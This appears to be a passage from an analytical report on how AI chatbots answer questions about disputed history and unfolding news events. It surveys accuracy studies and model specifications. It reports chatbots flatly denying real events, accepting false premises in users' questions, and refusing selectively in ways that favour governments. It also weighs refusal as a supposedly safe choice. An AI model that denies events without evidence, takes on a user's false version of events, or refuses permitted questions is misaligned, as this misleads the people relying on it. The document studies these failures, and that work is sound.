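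Answers in the four languages agreed almost perfectly on two of the statements. One was that the Romanian lands had been part of the Ottoman Empire to varying degrees and for varying periods. The other was that the regime of Ion Antonescu, Romania's wartime dictator, was responsible for the crimes committed during the Holocaust in Romania. Romanian politicians denied or played down those crimes for decades, so the second statement is a fairly demanding test of whether answers agree across languages.

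Answers about national disputes differed between languages. The researchers scored how closely the answers in each language agreed with the consensus of all the models and languages, where 1 means full agreement. Answers in Russian scored 0.15 on whether the communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were beyond dispute, and 0.31 on whether a population with the same language and culture remained in Dacia, roughly modern Romania, after the Romans left. Answers in Hungarian scored 0.38 on whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918.

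Some of the variation is noise. When the researchers repeated the yes-or-no questions four times, the answers were identical in only 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. The models also had to choose yes or no even if they lacked information, and sometimes gave a rating that contradicted their choice. The contrast between the Holocaust and Ceaușescu is too large to be only noise, but noise may explain the smaller differences.

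Answers in different languages can also mention different people without reaching different verdicts. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models in 12 languages who was responsible for each of 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. When they asked in Russian about the radio, 85% of answers named the Russian physicist Alexander Popov, compared with 48% in the other languages. In answers about the airplane, the Brazilian aviation pioneer Alberto Santos-Dumont appeared 81% of the time in Portuguese and 66% in other languages, while the Wright brothers appeared in almost all answers in every language. Across the study, asking in a claimant's own language raised the odds of a mention by about 80%.

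An answer counted as mentioning Popov even if it gave the credit to Guglielmo Marconi. Only 4.6% of the 75,896 answers named just one inventor. This share also varied with the wording of the question. It was 3.1% when the question named two candidates and 11.2% when the question simply asked who had invented something.

The amount written about a claimant may not fully explain these results. When the researchers controlled for the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question, the advantage of asking in the claimant's own language hardly shrank. But the length of one encyclopedia article is a poor measure of how often schoolbooks, newspapers and forums in that language mention Popov, so frequency of mention may still explain most of the advantage.

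### Disagreement between languages as a test

These studies suggest an easy way to check whether a claim is settled. A developer could translate the claim into twenty languages, ask a model about it many times in each, and see whether the answers vary more between languages than between repeats in the same language. If they do, the model could present the claim as disputed.

This test should work because people who write in Russian, Hungarian and Romanian have different schools, newspapers and national grievances, which makes them the kind of mixed group Tucker looks for. If writers in all three languages blame Antonescu's regime for its crimes, a shared bias is an unlikely explanation. But the test can still pass false claims and reject true ones.

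| | Answers agree across languages | Answers differ across languages |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled claim** | Ottoman rule over the Romanian lands | Facts about wartime atrocities in Ukraine |
| **Disputed claim** | Who deserves credit for MRI | Ceaușescu's early record on welfare |

The example of wartime atrocities comes from Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026), in *High-Risk Memories?*, who put 74 questions to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard in English, Ukrainian and Russian in September 2023. They compared the answers with what Western and Ukrainian experts have established. In the best cases, about half the answers agreed fully with the experts. Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian managed about 30% or less. The chatbots made more mistakes in some languages, and Bing Chat often failed to understand questions in Ukrainian, so the differences don't reflect any uncertainty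 among historians about the massacres. Those products are obsolete, but the same problem could easily occur today in a language with as little text as Sango.

Texts that conflict about Transylvania may also not disagree about the facts. The Hungarian census of 1910 recorded Romanian as the mother tongue of about 54% of the people there, a figure historians know well. Whether 54% makes a place "predominantly" Romanian remains open, and the answer could depend on a translator's choice of word.

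Official denial is a more serious problem. In 1970, text in Russian and Bulgarian would have contradicted text in English about who shot the Polish officers at Katyn. A model trained on all three would have had good reason to report that governments disagreed, but not that historians did. The same would be true now of a model trained on text about who shot down flight MH17. If disagreement between languages were enough to make a question open, any government that controlled its press could reopen a settled one by publishing enough denials. A developer would have to check who is behind the disagreement and whether they were free to say otherwise.

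The test also misses disputes that don't follow national lines. Guey and colleagues included magnetic resonance imaging as a control because the main claimants to its invention are all associated with English. Their supporters have argued about the credit for decades, but the language of the question made little or no difference to the answers. In that case the content of the answers revealed the dispute better than any comparison between languages, since about three quarters of them described the credit as fully contested.

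The test is least useful for live events. With search turned off, a model trained on no text about an event can't reveal any disagreement between sources. With search turned on, it may find twenty translations of the same agency report. A chatbot that compared news sites in many languages on the evening flight MH17 came down would have found close agreement on a death toll that the airline corrected the next day.

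## How chatbots answer about events still unfolding

On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Donald Trump announced that American forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours after the raid, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said that the United States had neither invaded Venezuela nor captured Maduro. Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture and suggested that such claims came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

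*Wired* called these answers "expected behavior", because its version of ChatGPT had no training data after September 2024. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism rejected that explanation. They asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and got the answer right. OpenAI had almost certainly not retrained the model in two days, so its knowledge was just as out of date as before.

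The comparison isn't perfect, since far more information about the raid was online by 5 January. But only some of the chatbots *Wired* tried gave wrong answers, so the news was probably available online on the first day.

Chatbots don't run a search for every question, because searching costs money and makes the user wait. Software decides whether to search from the wording of the question and its context, and the companies don't disclose how. The software probably makes the wrong choice most easily when the model can already answer confidently, and the training data of a model trained up to 2024 included plenty of text in which Maduro was president. Perplexity explained its own mistake differently, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and spent less computing power on it.

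### Denial and ignorance

"I have no information after September 2024" would have been an unhelpful answer too, but it would have done less harm. Suppose a reader has seen Trump's announcement and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is true. The reader also believes that when a chatbot gives a flat yes or no, it is right nine times in ten. After a flat denial, the reader should lower the probability to

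(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 14%.

A chatbot that admits it does not know leaves the probability at 60%, and the reader can look elsewhere. Perplexity's answer was worse than a plain denial because it also gave readers a reason to distrust the accurate reports they would find.

Chatbots do need to deny some claims. People were also sharing photographs of Maduro under armed guard, and the European Broadcasting Union's fact-check *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that Google's AI tools had produced some of them. A good answer that day would have confirmed the capture and rejected the photographs.

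A chatbot can justifiably deny an event if it has run a search that would have found the event if it were real. News agencies would report the capture of a president within minutes, so a proper search that finds nothing is strong evidence that the capture didn't happen. If the chatbot hasn't searched, it has no such evidence. Even a thorough search could miss a clash in a remote village, so in that case the chatbot should report only that it found nothing.

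Chatbots were making this mistake well before the raid on Caracas. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters questioned the free versions of four chatbots in May and June 2025. Two NASA astronauts had recently spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, but Gemini told a Finnish broadcaster that no NASA astronauts had been stuck in space and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

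### Same-day news from the BBC

When chatbots do search, they are now good at finding what the press has just reported. In the BBC test that Suzgun and colleagues ran in February 2026, four of the six chatbots answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. The best systems had scored about 60% on a comparable test in 2022 and just over 80% in 2024, although the questions were different.

| Model | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct on questions with a false premise | Noticed the false premise |
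|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

The ordinary questions were multiple choice, which raised the chatbots' scores. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the five options and compared 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 71% without them. Removing them lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 13 for Grok 4. Someone who asks about a war doesn't supply five possible answers, so the lower figure is closer to the accuracy users get.

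Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other five languages. The gap remains even without the weakest model. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, puts the other five models' error rate at about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent every question from a server in the United States, so the chatbots may have found more English pages than they would for a user in Delhi.

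Most of the mistakes came from searches that missed the right page, and only 3.3% came from misreading it. On the first evening of a disaster, there may be few right pages to find, particularly if the local press writes in a language search engines index badly.

Because the day's BBC article served as the answer key, a chatbot could be marked wrong for a correct answer. Had the test been run on the evening flight MH17 came down, the answer key would have put the death toll at 295, and a chatbot that gave the true figure of 298 would have lost a mark.

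The marking was also literal. When an article put a sum at "less than C$5m", the correct option was exactly C$5m. In another case, the article said "more than 34%" and the correct option was "34%". Reporters often use these qualifiers to signal that a figure may change, but the test rewarded chatbots for dropping them.

Some of the questions were about older facts. One asked when a district of Ankara had become separate from its neighbour, a detail from an article about its mayor's resignation. A score on "same-day news" therefore mixes claims that were still unsettled with claims that nobody had disputed for years. The researchers have published their questions and the chatbots' answers, so somebody could check in a year which of the BBC's details turned out to be correct.

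### Questions with a mistake in them

People often get a detail wrong when they ask about the news. To imitate this, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each question and gave the questions to four of the chatbots. One question asked what share of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave 53%, but credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that only matched the number would choose 53%, but the right choice was a sixth option, that there was not enough information to answer.

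On the same days, these chatbots answered 88–96% of ordinary questions correctly, but 19–70% of questions altered to include a false detail. GPT-5 scored 19%, barely better than guessing, and accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The researchers think the chatbots took the user's version of events as true and then searched for material that fitted it.

Detecting false details in a question and answering it correctly were partly separate skills. Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 detected fewer but answered more questions correctly, because its searches often found the right facts. For a live event, detection is probably more useful, because a user who learns that the question contains an error can check it, even if the chatbot answers incorrectly.

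These results come from 100 English questions per model, all written to mislead, and the researchers treat them as suggestive. Chatbots may find ordinary users' mistakes easier to spot. But the figures show that a score above 90% on well-formed questions is a poor guide to how a chatbot will handle one based on wrong information.

### False stories from three governments

Chatbots handled false premises much better in a test from mid-July 2026. The American public broadcaster NPR ran the test for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. They chose 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question and a leading one for each story, then put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude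 with web access on.

NPR counted an answer as a success only if it began by challenging the false story, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots succeeded about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June, all six chatbots pointed out that the premise was wrong.

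Answers that did only part of this counted as failures. For example, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, when the source was a fake video in the magazine's name. It didn't mention that it could find no official confirmation until the sixth paragraph, which many readers would not have reached.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Google's rejected the false stories most of the time, Microsoft Bing's failed to do so most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR also found that chatbots left false stories completely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, and that the summaries did so most often. It counted a search engine as leaving a story unchallenged only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the story uncritically.

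Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many of the failed answers contained useful context. The first objection is fair as a point about average performance. But people who have just watched the fake *Le Point* video are quite likely to ask questions that assume it is real, and they are the people who most need a good answer.

Chatbots did much better on propaganda than they had on Suzgun and colleagues' altered questions. The models had had five months to improve, but the propaganda questions were also easier in one respect. NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every false story, and other news outlets had probably covered many of them. Nobody had published a correction of the false details in the altered questions, because the researchers had just invented them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working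 paper with a similar pattern, in which AI tools did worse when doubtful sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. That is often the situation in the first hours of a live event.

All 15 stories were false, so a chatbot could have got full marks by denying everything. The version of ChatGPT that told *Wired* "That didn't happen" would have scored very well. A fairer test would mix false stories with surprising true ones and penalize wrong denials as heavily as wrong confirmations.

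NPR tested only in English. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), NewsGuard reported that 11 AI tools repeated false pro-China claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

### Why the error rates disagree

Depending on the headline, chatbots seem to get the news wrong 12% or 90% of the time. The higher figure comes from *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026 by Forum AI, an American start-up. Forum AI put 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other subjects to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It reported that 90% of the answers about elections had a factual error, a political slant, a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet, or some combination of these.

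Factual errors alone were much less common. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports them in nearly 36% of the same election answers. Across all subjects the rate was about 30%, ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. Some mistakes were small, such as a share price that was off by a few dollars, but Gemini also reported that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65–67% when the approved average was about 22%.

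| Test | When | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | 30 from broadcasters' audiences | Any significant problem | 45% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | 2,100 from BBC articles | Wrong option chosen | 12% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | 3,136 on news and public affairs | At least one factual error | 30% |
| NPR | July 2026 | 30 on false stories | Anything short of a full rebuttal | About 25% |

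Much of the disagreement comes from counting errors per answer instead of per claim. If an answer makes *n* separate claims, each with probability *p* of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − pⁿ.

A chatbot that is right about 98% of claims gets a single-fact question wrong 2% of the time. If it writes an answer with 20 claims, the chance of at least one error is about 33%. Forum AI's 30% and a score above 90% on the BBC questions could therefore come from equally accurate chatbots.

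Results also depend on how a study defines a problem. In the broadcasters' study, 31% of answers had serious problems with sources and 20% had serious problems with accuracy. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than its rivals, but almost entirely because of its sourcing. On accuracy, all four chatbots had problem rates between 18% and 22%. The broadcasters had also asked the chatbots to use the broadcasters' sites where possible, which gave Gemini many chances to credit a broadcaster with something it had never reported.

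NewsGuard counts a refusal as a failure. In a June 2025 audit of 11 chatbots, NewsGuard (2025) reported a failure rate of 40%, with 28% false answers and 12% non-answers. Under the same rule, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported failure rates on pro-China claims of 53% for Chinese chatbots and 24% for Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Counting refusals as failures makes sense when reporters have already disproved a claim, but "nobody knows yet" may be the best answer when the claim is still open. A company that trained its chatbot to do well on such audits might train it not to give that answer.

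Journalists marked the answers in the broadcasters' study by hand, while Forum AI used AI judges that agreed with its panel of experts 86% of the time. The judges and experts disagreed on the other 14% of verdicts, which is more than ChatGPT's 9% error rate. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, though the gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real.

The ranking of companies' chatbots also differs between the tests. ChatGPT was the most accurate in Forum AI's test, while GPT-5 came fifth of six on the BBC questions. Claude made factual errors in 41% of its answers to Forum AI's prompts but got 90% of the BBC questions right. Some of the difference is due to Forum AI testing newer models, such as GPT-5.5, and some to differences in subject and answer length.

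Comparing chatbots over time requires the same method at both dates, which the BBC used with its own questions. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, and the share with serious accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Chatbots have almost certainly improved since. No comparable public test seems to cover models released since July 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1, so nobody outside the companies can measure the improvement.

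### Open claims and settled ones

None of these tests measures whether an answer separated what investigators had established from what they were still trying to find out. The broadcasters came closest by rating how well each answer distinguished fact from opinion, and they found serious problems in 6% of answers. But a factual claim, such as "the missile came from separatist territory", can be unresolved without being an opinion.

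The study also includes examples of overconfidence, but it didn't measure how common the problem was. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know". Chatbots refused only 17 of the study's 3,113 questions. Two months after the Myanmar earthquake, they were asked how many people had died, and 47% of the answers had a significant problem apart from sourcing. The figure was 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll had kept changing, so many chatbots gave figures from different dates. The published results don't show how many warned the user that the figure might change again.

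Two possible answers about MH17, both from the week after the crash in July 2014, show what the existing tests would miss. The first states flatly that 298 people died and that a missile fired from separatist territory killed them. The second states the deaths just as plainly, but calls a missile the likely cause and attributes the evidence about who fired it. The second better reflects what anyone could know at the time, but an ordinary accuracy test using today's record would give the first full marks and might mark the second down for hedging.

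A test that rewarded the second answer would need a list of claims about each event, with a judgement of how well the evidence supported each one on the day of the question. Experts would have to make these judgements at the time, because two years later they would know how the investigation ended and would find it hard not to treat the claims that proved true as obvious from the start. The test would also have to repeat the questions as the evidence changed. Few researchers have tried this, although the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has run a before-and-after test and a study has been done of the 2026 Iran war.

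## Whether a model should report a dispute or judge it

Suppose a chatbot has found three accounts of the explosion at Port Alder, from the ministry, the opposition and a local newspaper. It could repeat whatever an official body has found, describe all three accounts, say which one the evidence favours, or decline to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules relevant to this choice, and the US government has rules for the models it buys. All three organisations want a model to be accurate and open about uncertainty, but their rules give less guidance on deciding which claims are uncertain.

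### What the written rules ask for

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, the public document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. The new version is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). By default, the model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

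That last rule matters for live events because the new Spec also tells the model to use past conversations and memories to work out what a person wants. If a man has spent months using ChatGPT to write leaflets for the opposition in Port Alder, the model could reasonably assume that he knows the city and skip the background, but it should not assume that he would like to hear that 200 people died.

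Under the new Spec, the model should also consider how a user might respond to information they have overlooked (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If somebody asks why the separatists blew up the terminal, a helpful answer would mention that nobody has shown they did. But OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what people "really" want may become paternalistic, so the model should give users the information and let them draw the conclusion.

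Telling a model to be objective doesn't tell it which claims the evidence has settled. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

People can also read the same rule differently. In August 2025 OpenAI compared the public's preferences with the choices of a model it had told to apply the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on the principles about honesty and expressing uncertainty. But OpenAI acknowledged that a sentence about fulfilling requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" could lead to quite different rankings of the same answers. Two people who both want a model to admit uncertainty could also disagree about whether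 the cause of a particular explosion is uncertain.

National law may sometimes decide whether a model reports a dispute or judges it. In the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised that adapting ChatGPT to a country would not override the Spec's stronger principles, "except as it relates to legal compliance". It also promised to be open about significant changes made because of local laws, especially where they could affect human rights. Both promises are among the Spec's "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged. If a government made it a crime to contradict its account of a war, the exception could cover that law, and users would depend on OpenAI to tell them about it.

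*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its models, asks Claude to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus" and to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones. It also asks Claude to be accurate on politically sensitive topics and lets it disagree with experts when it has good reason to. It calls deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and treats them as a breach of its honesty rules.

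The phrase about consensus doesn't specify whose consensus counts. In 1970, there was a consensus about who shot the Polish officers at Katyn only among historians who were free to disagree. The phrase also groups empirical disagreement with moral disagreement, although new evidence that can settle an empirical disagreement may do nothing to settle a moral one.

Askell and colleagues also want people across the political spectrum to see Claude, "rightly", as fair and trustworthy. The word "rightly" matters because plenty of people would call an accurate answer about Katyn unfair. Companies that build products on Claude can turn off its habit of giving balanced perspectives, for example to help people practise debating, but they cannot make it give users false information that could deceive them. A debating site could therefore have Claude argue only that a naval shell hit the ferry terminal,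 but could not have it present invented shell fragments as real evidence.

The US government's rules began with an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, explained to agencies how to apply it in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which sets out two principles from the order. Models must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". They must also be neutral, so developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

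The memorandum requires an agency that buys a language model to ask the seller for its acceptable use policy, technical documentation, user guidance, and a way to report answers that break the principles. The agency may also ask for the standing instructions on how the model should respond when reliable information is missing, contradictory or open to interpretation, and for the results of tests that use pairs of political questions. If the seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The rules exempt national security systems and don't regulate what chatbots tell the public. They will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

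Vought does not define "reliable information", and the definition can change what a model should say. Suppose an inquiry puts the death toll at 113 and the ministry still says 40. If both sources are reliable, the information is contradictory and the model should acknowledge uncertainty. If only the inquiry is reliable, there is no contradiction and the model should give 113. The agency that buys the model decides whether the model complies, even when the question is about a disaster that the agency itself handled badly. A company that wants to keep the contract would have a reason to make its model express more doubt about that disaster than the evidence justifies.

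### Defer to recognised institutions

One way to avoid relying on a company's judgement is to have the model repeat what courts, commissions of inquiry and scholarly bodies have found. The argument has three premises:

1. These institutions can collect evidence and question witnesses, which a chatbot cannot do.
2. They publish their reasons, so other people can find their mistakes.
3. A technology company has no public mandate to overrule them.

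If all three are true, the model should give the finding of the institution best placed to rule on the dispute, or tell the user that no such institution has ruled yet.

The premises fit the case of flight MH17 well. The Dutch judges tested evidence that no chatbot could have collected, and they answered the defence's arguments in detail in their judgment.

But if a model defers to institutions, somebody has to choose which ones. In 1944 a model could have deferred to Burdenko's commission or to the doctors whom Germany had brought to Katyn. Each group worked for a government that wanted to blame the other government. A Soviet developer would have recognised Burdenko's commission, so the rule would have protected the Soviet account, which blamed Germany for killings that the Soviets had carried out.

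A defender of the rule could answer that an institution should earn recognition by being independent of the parties, hearing the accused side's case and publishing evidence that others can check. The court in The Hague does well on these tests and Burdenko's commission does badly. Applying the tests still takes judgement, but a developer can write them down before an event happens, without knowing which side they will help. That seems an advantage over judging each dispute from scratch.

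The model must also avoid overstating a finding, for example by treating an acquittal as proof of innocence. The rule offers little help on the first evening, when the interior ministry may be the only institution that has taken a position on Port Alder.

### Describe every significant view

Alternatively, the model could explain who believes what and leave the judgement to the user. Supporters of this approach think that a model can describe opinions more reliably than it can decide between them, that adults are entitled to make up their own minds, and that people on both sides will keep using a chatbot that doesn't take sides. Askell and colleagues partly agree, and want Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions and to be wary of promoting its own views.

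Some evidence suggests that people often want information more than verdicts. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 5.75% of American conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only about 0.01% of conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked things like where a candidate stood on an issue. These figures are weaker evidence of what people want to know about live events, because a question such as who fired a missile has a correct answer, unlike the question of whom to vote for.

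The main danger is false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Suppose the evidence gives an account a probability *p* of being true, and a reader comes away giving it a probability *q*. A common measure of error is the squared distance between *q* and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the account is true and 0 if it is false. The reader's expected error is

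p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

A reader who is told two accounts, but not how well supported each one is, might give each a probability of 50%. The table compares that reader with one who is told the correct probability and one who is told that one account is almost certainly true.

| Probability on the evidence | Reader left at 50% | Reader told the correct probability | Reader told 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
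| 60% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the evidence is weak, leaving the reader at 50% adds almost no error and is much better than giving a confident verdict. When the evidence is strong, it makes the expected error about five times as large as it needs to be. A neutral description therefore does little harm on the day of an explosion, but it does a lot if the model is still giving it two years later. In practice, many readers will believe the side they already trusted instead of settling on 50%, and a bare list of views gives them no reason to change their minds.

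False balance also lets a government keep a question open by repeating its denials, because the model gives equal space to every account still in circulation.

An answer can be falsely balanced even if every sentence in it is true. Dutch judges, for example, blame a missile from separatist territory for the downing of Flight MH17, and Russia rejects this. An answer that reported only these two positions would leave a false impression, and Askell and colleagues rule out false impressions that come from selective emphasis or technically true statements.

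Supporters of description reasonably reply that the model can describe how much support each view has. It can explain which investigators accept an account, whether they worked independently, what evidence they had, and when several bodies relied on the same investigation. Anyone can check these statements more easily than a verdict that comes from a model's weights.

This reply makes description much more useful, but description then looks a lot like judgement, because the model has to decide which views are significant enough to include and which investigators are independent. By 2016, for example, the theory that a Ukrainian jet shot down MH17 deserved a sentence at most. And once a claim is settled, attributing it to its supporters can mislead. "Most historians believe that German troops entered Belgium in August 1914" wrongly suggests that there is doubt about it.

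### Weigh the evidence

A model could instead assess the accounts and tell the user how likely each one is. The argument for this is that evidence is rarely evenly balanced, even in the first week. It assumes that a capable model can compare more reports, in more languages, than most people have time to read. It also relies on Askell and colleagues' honesty rule that a speaker should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Under that rule, a model with good reason to think one account is 80% likely should neither state it as fact nor decline to judge.

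This position is attractive if the model's estimate is good. But a model's confidence may depend more on how often its training data repeat a claim, or on the language of the question, than on the evidence. A figure such as 80% could look rigorous while reflecting only how many press releases repeated the claim.

Developers could test for part of this problem by recording a model's probabilities for several hundred claims about live events, waiting until investigators have settled most of them, and checking whether about 80% of the claims it rated 80% likely turned out to be true. A model that fails should stop giving such figures. Even a model that passes might still be wrong about a particular country or language, since its average can be good while its record on a few wars is bad. So the model should also give its main evidence and the sources for it.

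The test works only for questions that later evidence can settle, such as who fired a missile or how many people died. It doesn't work for a claim that a reform program destroyed the national character, because no later discovery will show whether the model's 70% estimate was too high.

Some critics would also object to a company deciding public controversies at all. OpenAI made a related argument in March 2026, saying that if its models judged for themselves what is good for society instead of following a chain of instructions, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason for a model not to rule on whether a war was just, but a much weaker reason for it to stay silent about where a missile came from. A company doesn't impose its morality on anyone by reporting that the lines of sight in two photographs cross near a particular field.

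### Decline to answer

On one view, declining to answer is a model's safest choice when the evidence is poor and a mistake could get somebody hurt. If a model wrongly blames separatists on the night of an explosion, people from the same ethnic group could be attacked before anyone corrects the mistake. A refusal doesn't create a false belief, and the user can still read the news.

Askell and colleagues reject the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. A woman whose brother works at the ferry terminal needs to know which hospitals are taking the injured, and a model that refused to discuss the explosion would not tell her. Other users would probably go to social media, where they would find the accusation without any warning about the evidence.

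Refusals can also be biased. If a chatbot discusses one government's air strikes but declines to discuss another's, the second government benefits, even if each refusal looks cautious. NewsGuard's finding that Chinese chatbots often declined to answer questions about pro-China claims shows why a developer should look at the pattern of refusals as well as the wording.

The position is much stronger if the model withholds only its verdict. It could report the explosion, give the two death tolls with their sources, and explain that it won't name a culprit because nobody has published evidence that points to one. Askell and colleagues treat the duty to volunteer information as weak and the duty not to deceive as stronger, and they accept that possible harm to other people can justify withholding information. That might justify withholding the name of a suspect whom a crowd is looking for, but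 not being vague just to prevent complaints.

A developer could swap the parties in a dispute to check whether a model withholds judgment because the evidence is weak. If the model names a culprit when the evidence points to an unpopular militia but declines to name one when equally good evidence points to an ally of the developer's government, the strength of the evidence isn't the reason.

### One answer for millions of people

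A popular chatbot may give the same wrong answer to people in every country, while a newspaper's mistake misleads its own readers. Askell and colleagues point out that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They suggest treating an answer as a policy and asking what response would be best if 1,000 different people sent the same message. For a question about Port Alder, the 1,000 might include relatives, reporters, people planning revenge and schoolchildren with homework.

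Suppose a million people want to know who caused an explosion. If they divide evenly among 100 newspapers, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, an average of 200,000 people are misled, and there is almost no chance that most of the newspapers are wrong at once. If everyone instead asks one chatbot with a 90% chance of being right, the average number misled falls to 100,000, but there is a 10% chance that all million people are misled.

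The chatbot is the better source for any one reader, but when it is wrong, nobody has a neighbour who read a different account. In practice the contrast is less sharp, because newspapers copy the same agency reports and people use several chatbots. Those chatbots may still make the same mistakes, since developers train them on much of the same text.

Agreement among users would also stop being useful evidence. If a million people believe that the separatists did it because they got that answer from one model, Tucker would count that as one opinion. Some of those people would repeat the answer in posts and articles, which developers would collect to train the next model. Its training data could then contain an apparently broad consensus that began with the previous model.

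A large audience is a reason for a model to avoid overconfidence in either direction, and to give people the evidence they would need to notice a mistake. People sometimes treat it as a reason for neutrality, but a neutral answer reaches just as many people. If a chatbot tells a million users that nobody knows what hit flight MH17, it misleads all of them.

### Whether the killings in Bosnian towns were genocide

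The choice between the four positions matters most when people agree on the facts but disagree on what to call them. Everyone who accepts the courts' findings agrees that Bosnian Serb forces murdered and expelled large numbers of people from Bosnian towns in 1992. It is harder to decide whether those crimes were genocide, as the later massacre at Srebrenica was.

The Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted Radovan Karadžić of genocide in those towns, and the International Court of Justice ruled in 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia, that only the Srebrenica massacre was genocide. But in 1997 a German court had convicted Nikola Jorgić, the leader of a Serb paramilitary group, of genocide for crimes around the town of Doboj in 1992. The German judges thought a person could intend to destroy a group as a social unit without intending to kill its members on a large scale, while the international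 courts required an intent to destroy the group physically or biologically. Jorgić complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which decided in 2007 that the German reading was reasonable and that his conviction had not violated his rights.

A user who asks whether the 1992 killings were genocide would get quite different answers under the four positions.

| Position | What the model would answer | Where it could go wrong |
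|---|---|---|
| Defer to institutions | The two international courts found genocide only at Srebrenica. | It turns "not proved" into "did not happen", or leaves out the German court. |
| Describe every view | Some courts rejected the charge and a German court accepted it, because they read the definition differently. | It lists people who deny the killings as one more view. |
| Weigh the evidence | The killings and expulsions are certain. The answer on genocide depends mainly on what "destroy" means. | It gives one percentage for a question that is partly about a definition. |
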